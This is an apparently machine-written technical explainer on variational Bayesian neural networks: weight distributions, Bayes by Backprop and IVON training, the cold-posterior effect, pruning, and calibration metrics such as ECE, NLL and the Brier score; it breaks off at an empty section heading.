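# Variational Bayesian neural networks: sparsity, pruning and uncertainty estimates

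## What a variational Bayesian neural network is

A variational Bayesian neural network is a neural network in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. An ordinary neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels, through several layers of simple units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on units in the next layer, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, which specifies how to update a distribution over the weights given data. "Variational" refers to an approximation that makes this calculation feasible. Researchers want to use the distributions to judge how far to trust each prediction and to find weights the network can do without.

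### Many networks in place of one

Ordinary training gives each weight a single value. The trained network always gives the same output for the same input, and that output doesn't show how much it depends on those particular values. Other values might have fitted the training examples equally well and given a different answer elsewhere. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) showed this on a small problem by fitting networks to noisy points along a wavy curve, then looking at input ranges with no data. Many continuations of the curve were possible there. The ordinary network followed one of them and its error band shrank to nothing, while the network with distributions over its weights produced a band that widened away from the data.

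To get a prediction from such a network, a program draws one value for each weight from that weight's distribution, which produces an ordinary network, and runs the input through it. It repeats this with new draws. In the standard procedure, which *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) sets out, the average of the outputs is the prediction and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. If fifty draws all give a photograph about a 95% chance of showing a cat, the prediction for that photograph depends little on the exact weights. If the draws range from 10% to 95%, it depends heavily on them, which the output of a single network would not show.

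### Prior, posterior and approximation

The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) introduce Bayes' rule with a medical test. In the example, one person in a thousand has an infection and the test is right 80% of the time. A positive result raises a person's probability of infection from 0.1% to only 0.4%, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones. The 0.1% is the prior, or the probability before the evidence, and the 0.4% is the posterior, or the probability after it.

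For a neural network, the hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights, $w$, and the evidence is the training data, $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(w)$ is often a bell curve around zero for each weight. The term $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a network with those weights accounts for the training data. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ is therefore high for settings that fit the data and that the prior did not already make very unlikely. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over all possible networks, each counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

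$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and a network's layered form gives no formula for it. Approximating the integral on a grid is infeasible, because even two trial values per weight would give $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network of a million weights. The posterior also lacks a convenient shape. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a distribution with many peaks over millions of dimensions.

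Variational inference approximates the posterior instead of computing it exactly. The researcher picks a family of simple distributions and uses gradient descent, as in ordinary network training, to search for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own independent bell curve, with a mean (the best single guess) and a standard deviation (how far the weight typically strays from it). In the notation of *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), this is $q(W) = \prod_{ij} \mathcal{N}(w_{ij} \mid \mu_{ij}, \sigma_{ij}^2)$. A network of a million weights needs only two million trained numbers, from which one can sample any number of different networks.

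Treating the weights as independent can make the uncertainty estimates too low. Suppose that, on all the training inputs, the answer depends almost entirely on the sum of two weights. The data then determine the sum closely but barely constrain the difference, so if one weight is higher, the other has to be lower. If each weight has a true posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 3.8. The closest mean-field Gaussian, by the measure that variational inference uses, gives each weight a variance of only 0.19 and the difference a variance of 0.38, which is ten times too small. This does little harm on inputs like the training data, where only the sum matters, but on an unusual input where the difference matters, the uncertainty comes out much too low. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that variational methods tend to underestimate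 uncertainty, though they saw no ill effects in their own experiments.

### What the uncertainty refers to

The standard account divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler gives slightly different readings, and taking more readings does not make the ruler more precise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more training data could supply. For example, a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat will do badly on cats until it is trained on more of them. Both examples come from Valdenegro-Toro.

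Distributions over weights are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. For example, the average prediction might be 50% cat for each of two photographs. For the first, every draw of the weights gives 50%, perhaps because the picture is too blurred for anyone to tell, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, half the draws give 99% and half give 1%. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the training data are consistent with both answers and more data might settle which is right.

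The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if someone measures an additional feature of each case, so it is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements. Epistemic uncertainty has competing definitions. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, discusses a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the two-way view itself contradictory. Disagreement is the natural definition for variational networks because they measure disagreement between draws of the weights, but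 two papers that both report "epistemic uncertainty" may not be reporting the same quantity.

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated when, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so it can't be judged from a single one. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) stress in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that calibration is separate from accuracy, so an accurate network can be poorly calibrated and an inaccurate one well calibrated. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right predictions from its wrong ones.

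Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on upright handwritten digits might be given rotated ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an online service whose data change with the time of day, the season and fashion. It also distinguishes inputs that still have a correct label, like the rotated digit, from inputs that have none, like a letter. Accuracy usually falls on rotated digits, and the model's confidence should ideally fall with it. Any digit is a wrong answer for a letter, so the best the model can do is spread its probability widely.

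### Two yardsticks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble, the simplest serious alternative to Bayesian networks. They train the same network several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default. The method needs no prior and almost no change to ordinary training code, so it is the practical baseline for variational networks. A variational network has twice as many trained parameters as an ordinary network and needs many weight samples per prediction, so it ought to offer something that five ordinary networks do not.

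Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the theoretical benchmark. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose shape comes from the posterior. Over a long enough run, the points where the particle stops after each slide are samples from the true posterior, but such a run can take a huge amount of computation. For a 20-layer image classifier, Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised chips, and one experiment took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They wanted to know what a Bayesian network would predict without approximations made to save computation, and did not propose the method for practical use.

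A variational network could match the true posterior better and still be less useful. In the image tests of Izmailov and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better than deep ensembles on familiar images but worse on corrupted ones. In the same study, the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the predictions of standard variational inference were, even though deep ensembles are not explicitly designed to compute a posterior.

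### Weights as a message

The method began as an argument about how to send data in as few bits as possible. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who has the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and its errors so that the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A network that memorises its training examples makes tiny errors but needs many bits to describe its weights, and it tends to do badly on new cases.

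Exact weights waste bits wherever precision does not matter, so Hinton and van Camp made each weight a Gaussian. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value from the Gaussian and transmits that value at full price. The receiver, who now has the weights and the errors, can rerun the training procedure, recover the Gaussian, and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits have crossed for free, and the sender deducts them from the bill. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace this trick to work by Wallace in 1990. For a weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, the net cost is

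$$\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - \sigma_p^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

in units of about 1.44 bits. With $\sigma_p = 1$, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, because it is identical to the prior, and it carries no information about the data either. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the weight's distribution and the prior, and it survives in today's training objective as the KL term, the penalty on weights that depart from the prior.

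Weights that add nothing to the KL penalty are obvious candidates for removal. Pruning sets weights to zero and removes them from the network. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, so a network with 95 of every 100 weights pruned has a sparsity of 95%.

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each, with 105 training cases for a network of 521 weights. They reported relative error, where 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.967 with ordinary weights and no penalty, 0.317 with the best conventional penalty on large weights, and 0.286 with noisy weights and the description-length cost. But the shortest message came from a nearly empty network that ignored its inputs and output the average, for a score of about 1. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment". To avoid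 this solution, they began training with the weight cost at a twentieth of its full strength and raised it in steps. This is an early example of what later researchers call overpruning, in which variational training switches off parts of a network that it needs to fit the data.

Few people adopted the method. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves attributed this to its integrals, which have exact solutions only for very simple networks. He estimated them by randomly sampling the weights instead, which made the approach usable for most kinds of network. On a speech-recognition benchmark, his network of 139,536 weights got 23.8% of speech sounds wrong, against 27.1% for the same network with plain training. After he pruned it to 22.3% of its weights and retrained it, the error was 23.3%.

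Four years later Blundell and colleagues removed a bias from Graves's gradient estimates, allowed a wider choice of priors, and named the resulting algorithm Bayes by Backprop. In a network of 2.4 million weights for reading handwritten digits, they deleted the 95% of weights whose means were smallest relative to their standard deviations. The error rate rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%, but this result comes from one network on an easy task, with test digits of the same kind as the training digits.

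### Why this bears on safety

Ovadia and colleagues cite medical diagnosis from images and self-driving cars as areas where people already act on the outputs of neural networks. If a system's confidence is low in the cases it is likely to get wrong, it can pass those cases to a person. Pruning is useful because a sparse network can need less computation and memory, as *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) notes. A network with 120,000 active weights may also be easier to check than one with 2.4 million, though it can still be hard to understand.

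The mathematics guarantees neither safe abstention nor safe pruning. Abstaining when the network is uncertain protects people only if its confidence is reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where a mean-field Gaussian is liable to understate uncertainty. Pruning is safe only if rare cases don't depend on the deleted weights, and an average error rate on familiar digits can hide failures on rare ones. Both also rely on the same weight distributions. A weight with a wide distribution around zero may be one the network never needed or one that the KL term has suppressed, and you can't tell which from the standard deviation alone.

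## Training a distribution over the weights

Training searches for the weight distribution closest to a posterior that nobody can compute. A few lines of algebra make this possible.

### The objective

Write $q(w)$ for the trainable distribution. Its KL divergence from the posterior is the average of $\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. Bayes' rule turns $\log p(w \mid D)$ into $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$, which gives

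$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)] = \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] + \log p(D)$$

The last term contains the intractable integral, but it has the same value for every candidate $q$, so the search can ignore it. Minimising the rest is the same as maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)]$$

The expected log-likelihood, on the left, measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. For a classifier, it is the negative of the usual training loss, summed over the examples and averaged over draws. The KL term penalizes $q$ for departing from the prior. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* that $\mathcal{L}$ plus the divergence from the posterior always equals $\log p(D)$, so raising $\mathcal{L}$ lowers the divergence by the same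 amount.

Optimizing the objective over all distributions $q$ gives the exact posterior, a 1988 result of Zellner's that Khan (2025) recalls in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*. The approximation error therefore comes from restricting $q$ to a simple family such as the mean-field Gaussian, and from stopping the search before it reaches the best member of that family.

### Bayes by Backprop

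Gradient descent requires the derivatives of the cost with respect to each weight's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but the cost is an average over weights drawn from the distribution that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ define. Blundell and colleagues separate the randomness from these parameters. For each weight, the program draws a number $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and sets $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. For a given $\epsilon$, $w$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

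The program then runs the training examples through the network with these weights, and ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to each weight. Raising $\mu$ slightly raises $w$ by the same amount, so the gradient for $\mu$ is $g$. Raising $\sigma$ slightly changes $w$ by $\epsilon$ times as much, so the gradient for $\sigma$ is $g\epsilon$. The program adds the gradients of the KL term, moves $\mu$ and $\sigma$ a small step against their total gradients, and repeats the process with new noise.

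Suppose a weight has $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the prior has standard deviation 1, and the draw is $\epsilon = 1.2$, so that $w = 0.62$. If backpropagation returns $g = 2$, the data contribute 2 to the gradient for $\mu$ and 2.4 to the gradient for $\sigma$. The KL term adds $\mu = 0.5$ to the gradient for $\mu$ and $\sigma - 1/\sigma = -9.9$ to the gradient for $\sigma$. The totals are 2.5 and −7.5, so this step lowers the mean and widens the distribution. The average over many steps matters more than any single step, since $\epsilon = -1.2$ with the same $g$ would have reversed the data's effect on $\sigma$.

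A training step could make $\sigma$ negative, so Blundell and colleagues instead train a number $\rho$ that can take any value and set $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. They also estimate the KL term from the same random draw instead of using a formula, which allows priors for which no formula exists. Where a formula was available, they found the two approaches performed about equally.

The user has to choose a starting value for $\sigma$. Setting $\rho = -3$ gives a standard deviation of 0.049, and $\rho = -5$ gives 0.0067. If $\sigma$ starts too large, the noise in the weights can swamp what the network is learning. If it starts very small, the network trains almost like an ordinary one, and the standard deviations may need many steps to grow.

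The weight on the KL term is easier to get wrong. Each pass through all $M$ minibatches should count the KL term exactly once. Graves gave each minibatch an equal share, $1/M$. Blundell and colleagues preferred a share of $2^{M-i}/(2^M - 1)$ for minibatch $i$, so the first carries about half of the KL term and the tenth about a thousandth. They wanted the prior to dominate early on, when the data have barely changed the weights. Both schemes assume that the loss is summed over the examples in a minibatch. Much training code averages it instead, and the right factor is then $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Using $1/M$ with an averaged loss and minibatches of 128 makes the KL term 128 times too strong.

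### Less noise in the gradients

Bayes by Backprop usually draws one set of weights for a whole minibatch, so every example in it shares the same random error. Kingma and colleagues worked out the consequence. If each example's log-likelihood has variance $V$ and any two examples have covariance $C$, the variance of the estimate for a minibatch of $B$ examples is proportional to

$$\frac{V}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C$$

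Only the first term shrinks as the minibatch grows. With $V = 1$ and $C = 0.1$, going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and lowers the total only from 0.109 to 0.101. With no covariance, the variance would have fallen tenfold.

Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so each example would need a million random numbers. The local reparameterisation trick avoids this by sampling the sum that each unit receives, since the weights affect the loss only through these sums. If the weights are independent Gaussians, each sum is also Gaussian, with mean $\sum a_i \mu_i$ and variance $\sum a_i^2 \sigma_i^2$ for inputs $a_i$. For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.3, and standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2 receives a sum with mean −0.1 and variance 0.17.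 Drawing one number per unit reduces the layer's random numbers from a million to 1,000 per example.

The trick also makes the gradients less noisy for a separate reason. When the program samples weights, a thousand random numbers feed into each unit, and it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. With the trick, only one random number feeds into each unit, so its effect on the loss is much easier to measure.

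### IVON, line by line

Bayes by Backprop treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as unrelated numbers and applies an ordinary optimiser to each. Khan argues that this is slow because it ignores how the two jointly shape the distribution. A natural gradient accounts for this by rescaling each step according to how much it changes the distribution. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) introduced an optimiser based on this idea, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), as a replacement for Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks.

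For each weight, IVON stores a mean $m$, a running gradient $g$ and a running estimate $h$ of the loss's curvature, or how sharply the average loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. The user sets a learning rate $\alpha$, a weight decay $\delta$ that acts as the prior, two memory factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and an effective sample size $\lambda$, normally $N$. Each training step runs as follows.

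1. Draw $\theta = m + \sigma\epsilon$ and compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss at $\theta$, by ordinary backpropagation on a minibatch.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h = \hat g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$. Suppose the loss has its minimum at $m$ and a curvature of 0.5. If the draw lands a distance $d$ away, the gradient there is $0.5d$ and the estimate is $0.5\,d^2/\sigma^2$. Since $d^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the estimate averages 0.5.
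3. Update the running gradient, $g \leftarrow \beta_1 g + (1-\beta_1)\hat g$, as Adam does.
4. Update the running curvature, $h \leftarrow \beta_2 h + (1-\beta_2)\hat h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta_2)^2 (h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$. The first two terms are a plain moving average. Single estimates $\hat h$ are noisy and often negative, and a negative $h+\delta$ would make the standard deviation meaningless. The extra term prevents this: $h+\delta$ can never fall below half its previous value in one step.
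5. Divide $g$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ at step $t$, because it started from zero and is too small at first. Call the result $\bar g$.
6. Move the mean, $m \leftarrow m - \alpha(\bar g + \delta m)/(h+\delta)$. The $\delta m$ pulls it towards zero, as a prior centred on zero should.
7. Set the standard deviation, $\sigma \leftarrow 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}$.

The same quantity, $h+\delta$, determines both the step size and the standard deviation, so a weight with a wide distribution also moves in large steps. Adam's update has a similar form, but Adam does not sample weights, and it divides by the square root of an average squared gradient instead of by a curvature.

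In IVON, the starting curvature $h_0$ determines the starting $\sigma$. Shen and colleagues tested a range of $h_0$ values with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten categories. Accuracy was 9.9% at $h_0 = 0.001$, about the same as guessing. It rose to 86.7% at 0.01, peaked at 92.7% at 0.5, and fell slightly to 92.3% at 5. With 50,000 training images and ignoring weight decay, $h_0 = 0.001$ gives a starting standard deviation of about 0.14, and $h_0 = 0.5$ gives about 0.006. In this test, starting with too much noise therefore reduced accuracy far more than starting with too little.

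They also advise keeping $\beta_2$ extremely close to 1, such as 0.99999, because training was sometimes unstable at 0.9999. One draw of the weights per step is often enough, though more draws improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10, with diminishing returns. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current minibatch.

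### Why some weights stay uncertain

The formula for IVON's standard deviation also follows from the gradients in Bayes by Backprop. When the loss has average curvature $h$, the data's contribution to the gradient for $\sigma$ averages $Nh\sigma$. A Gaussian prior with precision $s_0$ (one divided by its variance) contributes $s_0\sigma - 1/\sigma$. Training settles where the total is zero:

$$Nh\sigma + s_0\sigma - \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nh + s_0}}$$

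IVON's last step gives the same result with $\lambda = N$ and $\delta = s_0/N$. IVON builds on *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021), which states the general condition that, at the optimum, the Gaussian's precision matches the second derivatives of the loss, with the prior counted as part of the loss.

With $N = 1000$ and $s_0 = 1$, a weight with $h = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{501} = 0.045$. If the data do not constrain a weight, $h = 0$ and it keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1. A hundred times more data would reduce the first weight's standard deviation about tenfold and leave the second's unchanged.

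An unfamiliar input can make predictions from different draws of the weights disagree. For example, if a digit classifier's training images all have a black corner pixel, with value 0, the weights leaving that pixel always multiply zero. They never affect the loss, so their distributions stay as wide as the prior. This makes no difference on an ordinary digit, where the corner is black. On an image with a bright corner, each draw of the weights sends a different signal into the network, and the predictions can vary widely.

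The formula applies to each weight with the others held fixed, so it leaves out combinations of weights that could change together without worsening the fit. This is the independence problem from the previous section. A wide distribution can also be a sign of overpruning.

### Reading a prediction

A program can turn the scatter into numbers using entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a probability in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of yes, the entropy is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. With $S$ draws of the weights giving probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_S$ and an average $\bar p$, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

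$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that each sampled network reports on average. The epistemic part is whatever their disagreement adds.

| Predictions from two draws | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
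| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The rows match the two kinds of 50% cat photograph in the previous section, which the average alone cannot tell apart.

The split needs enough weight draws, because with few draws the estimate of the epistemic part tends to be too low. With one draw it is always zero, since there are no other predictions to compare with, and with two it cannot exceed 1 bit.

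### The KL weight and cold posteriors

Many researchers multiply the KL term by a factor below 1, the KL weight, because the network then predicts better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) collected examples of this from published variational work in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* Some used weights between 1/2 and 1/10, and one used weights from 0.001 down to 0.00001.

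A KL weight of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times. In the example above, the constrained weight's standard deviation falls from 0.045 to 0.014, and the unconstrained weight's stays at 1. The result is called a tempered posterior. A cold posterior is the whole posterior raised to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1, which sharpens the prior as well. At $T = 0.1$ the constrained weight's standard deviation is again 0.014, but the unconstrained weight's falls to 0.32. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) shows that for Gaussian priors the two versions differ only in the width of the prior. In IVON, raising $\lambda$ above $N$ without changing the weight decay produces the cold version.

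Wenzel and colleagues found that Bayesian neural networks predicted better at temperatures well below $T = 1$, although $T = 1$ should predict best if the prior, the likelihood and the inference are all right. A variational approximation was not the cause, because they used sampling methods related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that work on minibatches. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, predictions at $T = 1$ were worse than those of a single ordinary network. They improved markedly below $T = 0.1$ and stayed better down to 0.0001. A text classifier for film reviews did best between 0.01 and 0.2. On synthetic data generated from the assumed prior, $T = 1$ was best, which suggested that the sampler was sound. They concluded that something was wrong with the Bayesian model and questioned the value of approximating its posterior more accurately.

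Izmailov and colleagues disputed this using a sampler that used far more compute. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. They then reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on the image task and traced the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmented copies carry some extra information, but the standard posterior counts each image once however many versions the network sees. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the result at $T = 1$ as underfitting, with low accuracy even on the training images. Lowering the temperature partly corrects this undercounting.

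Augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that some models still show part of the effect after augmentation is accounted for, and that no single cause had explained the effect completely. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained networks without augmentation on three image collections, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The variational methods Bayes by Backprop and IVON still did clearly better at low temperatures. Methods that train several interacting networks showed a weaker effect.

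The mean-field approximation is a likely reason. For the two correlated weights in the previous section, it makes the variance of the difference ten times too small and the variance of the sum too large (0.38 instead of 0.2). If predictions on familiar inputs depend only on the sum, the network is underconfident on those inputs. A temperature of 0.53 corrects the variance of the sum but makes the variance of the difference 19 times too small.

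Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that this pattern holds generally in linear regression with a prior of equal width in all directions. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is never below the exact one. The problem grows with the number of weights. In an artificial case with 1,024 weights and data along a single direction, the mean-field prediction on familiar inputs was almost as uncertain as the prior's. On real regression tasks, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. Their evidence for neural networks is thin, consisting of two networks trained with IVON on a wavy curve. The wider network was much less certain where it had data.

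Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling improved predictions on noisy images, but they scored predictions against the correct labels, whereas Odgers and colleagues mostly scored closeness to the exact posterior. The two results are compatible because the exact posterior does badly on corrupted images, so a temperature can improve a network's predictions while moving it further from the exact posterior.

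Whether a cold posterior is still Bayesian depends partly on the definition. Wenzel and colleagues call it a sharp deviation. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) maintains that tempering is compatible with Bayesian principles, and *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a tempered posterior is the exact posterior for a different likelihood and prior. This is a fair defence of tempering as a way to improve predictions, but a weaker defence of the standard deviations, because the different model was chosen by trying temperatures until predictions on held-out data improved. With a KL weight of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.014 no longer describes the uncertainty about a weight after 1,000 examples under the researcher's stated prior. As the temperature approaches zero, all draws from a mean-field Gaussian converge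 to the same weights, and the epistemic part of the predictive uncertainty vanishes for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

Cheng and colleagues advise tuning the temperature before working on the shape of the prior, which is sensible if only familiar inputs matter. Their results are less conclusive about IVON, which trailed the other methods even at its best temperature. Shen and colleagues found that IVON beat ordinary training without cooling, with $\lambda$ at about $N$. Part of the gap may arise because Cheng and colleagues searched over the learning rate, its schedule and the minibatch size, but not $h_0$, which moved accuracy from 10% to 93% in the earlier study.

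### What it costs

IVON's training time is close to that of an ordinary optimiser. On CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, Shen and colleagues timed it at 0.38 hours, the same as Adam with weight decay. An older related method that squares each example's gradient separately took 0.68 hours. IVON was slower than Adam on GPT-2-style language models, taking 18.5 hours against 15.0 for 125 million weights and 44.7 against 37.5 for 355 million. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra sampling step and unoptimised code caused the slowdown. A later study, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), reports a sampling overhead of only about 1%. Memory use hardly changes on small networks, because Adam also stores two running averages per weight. Drawing several sets of weights per training step takes more computation, since each set needs its own forward and backward pass.

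Prediction takes a lot of computation because each draw of the weights needs a full pass through the network. The 64 draws that Shen and colleagues used take about 64 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction, while a deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much. However, the ensemble needs five training runs, while a variational network needs only one. A user who wants only the most likely label can skip the sampling and use the mean weights. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, this gave 77.30% accuracy, compared with 77.46% for 64 draws. But using only the means gives a single network, so there is no disagreement between draws to measure.

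## Measuring calibration on familiar data

Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. The easiest test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and a good result on that test is a minimum requirement.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top label. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, counting each bin by its share of the predictions:

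$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 28 | 0.7 | +0.1 |

The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.10$, which doesn't show that the model is overconfident on 60 predictions and underconfident on the other 40. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann et al. (2023) proposed a signed version that drops the absolute value, so a negative result means the model is overconfident on average. They argue that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence when people rely on the stated confidence. In the example, the signed error is $-0.06 + 0.04 = -0.02$, because the overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel. Whatever the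 bins, the signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, here $0.76 - 0.78$. Seligmann et al. found that the two measures usually have about the same size, because most models are either overconfident or underconfident almost everywhere, but they still report both.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Putting all 100 predictions into one bin would lower it from 0.10 to 0.02. It is also noisy on small test sets. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on a bin of 100 predictions will typically be off by about 0.04, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. The ECE also covers only the top label, so the probabilities of the other labels could be badly wrong without affecting it.

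The most serious weakness of expected calibration error (ECE) is that a useless model can score well. When Shen and colleagues varied IVON's starting curvature, the network with the lowest ECE, 0.003, did no better than guessing. It gave each of the ten labels a probability of about 10%, so its confidence matched its accuracy.

### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures penalise a model that can't distinguish between inputs. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct label. The Brier score is the sum, over the labels, of the squared difference between each label's probability and the truth (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others). Lower is better for both, and in expectation a model does best on either by reporting the true probabilities.

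If the 100 predictions above are answers to yes-or-no questions, the scores are as follows.

| Stated confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 questions, 0.6 on 40 | 0.10 | 0.580 | 0.380 |
| 0.8 on the same 60, 0.7 on the same 40 | 0 | 0.545 | 0.360 |
| 0.76 on all 100 | 0 | 0.551 | 0.365 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the model that separates easier questions from harder ones has a slightly better NLL and Brier score.

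Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so an improvement in either may only mean that the model gets more answers right. A few confident mistakes can dominate the NLL but barely change the Brier score. If a model gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, that single prediction adds 13.8 to the total NLL, as much as about 62 correct answers at 80% confidence. The Brier score can't exceed 2 for any prediction, so it hardly distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

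### IVON on images

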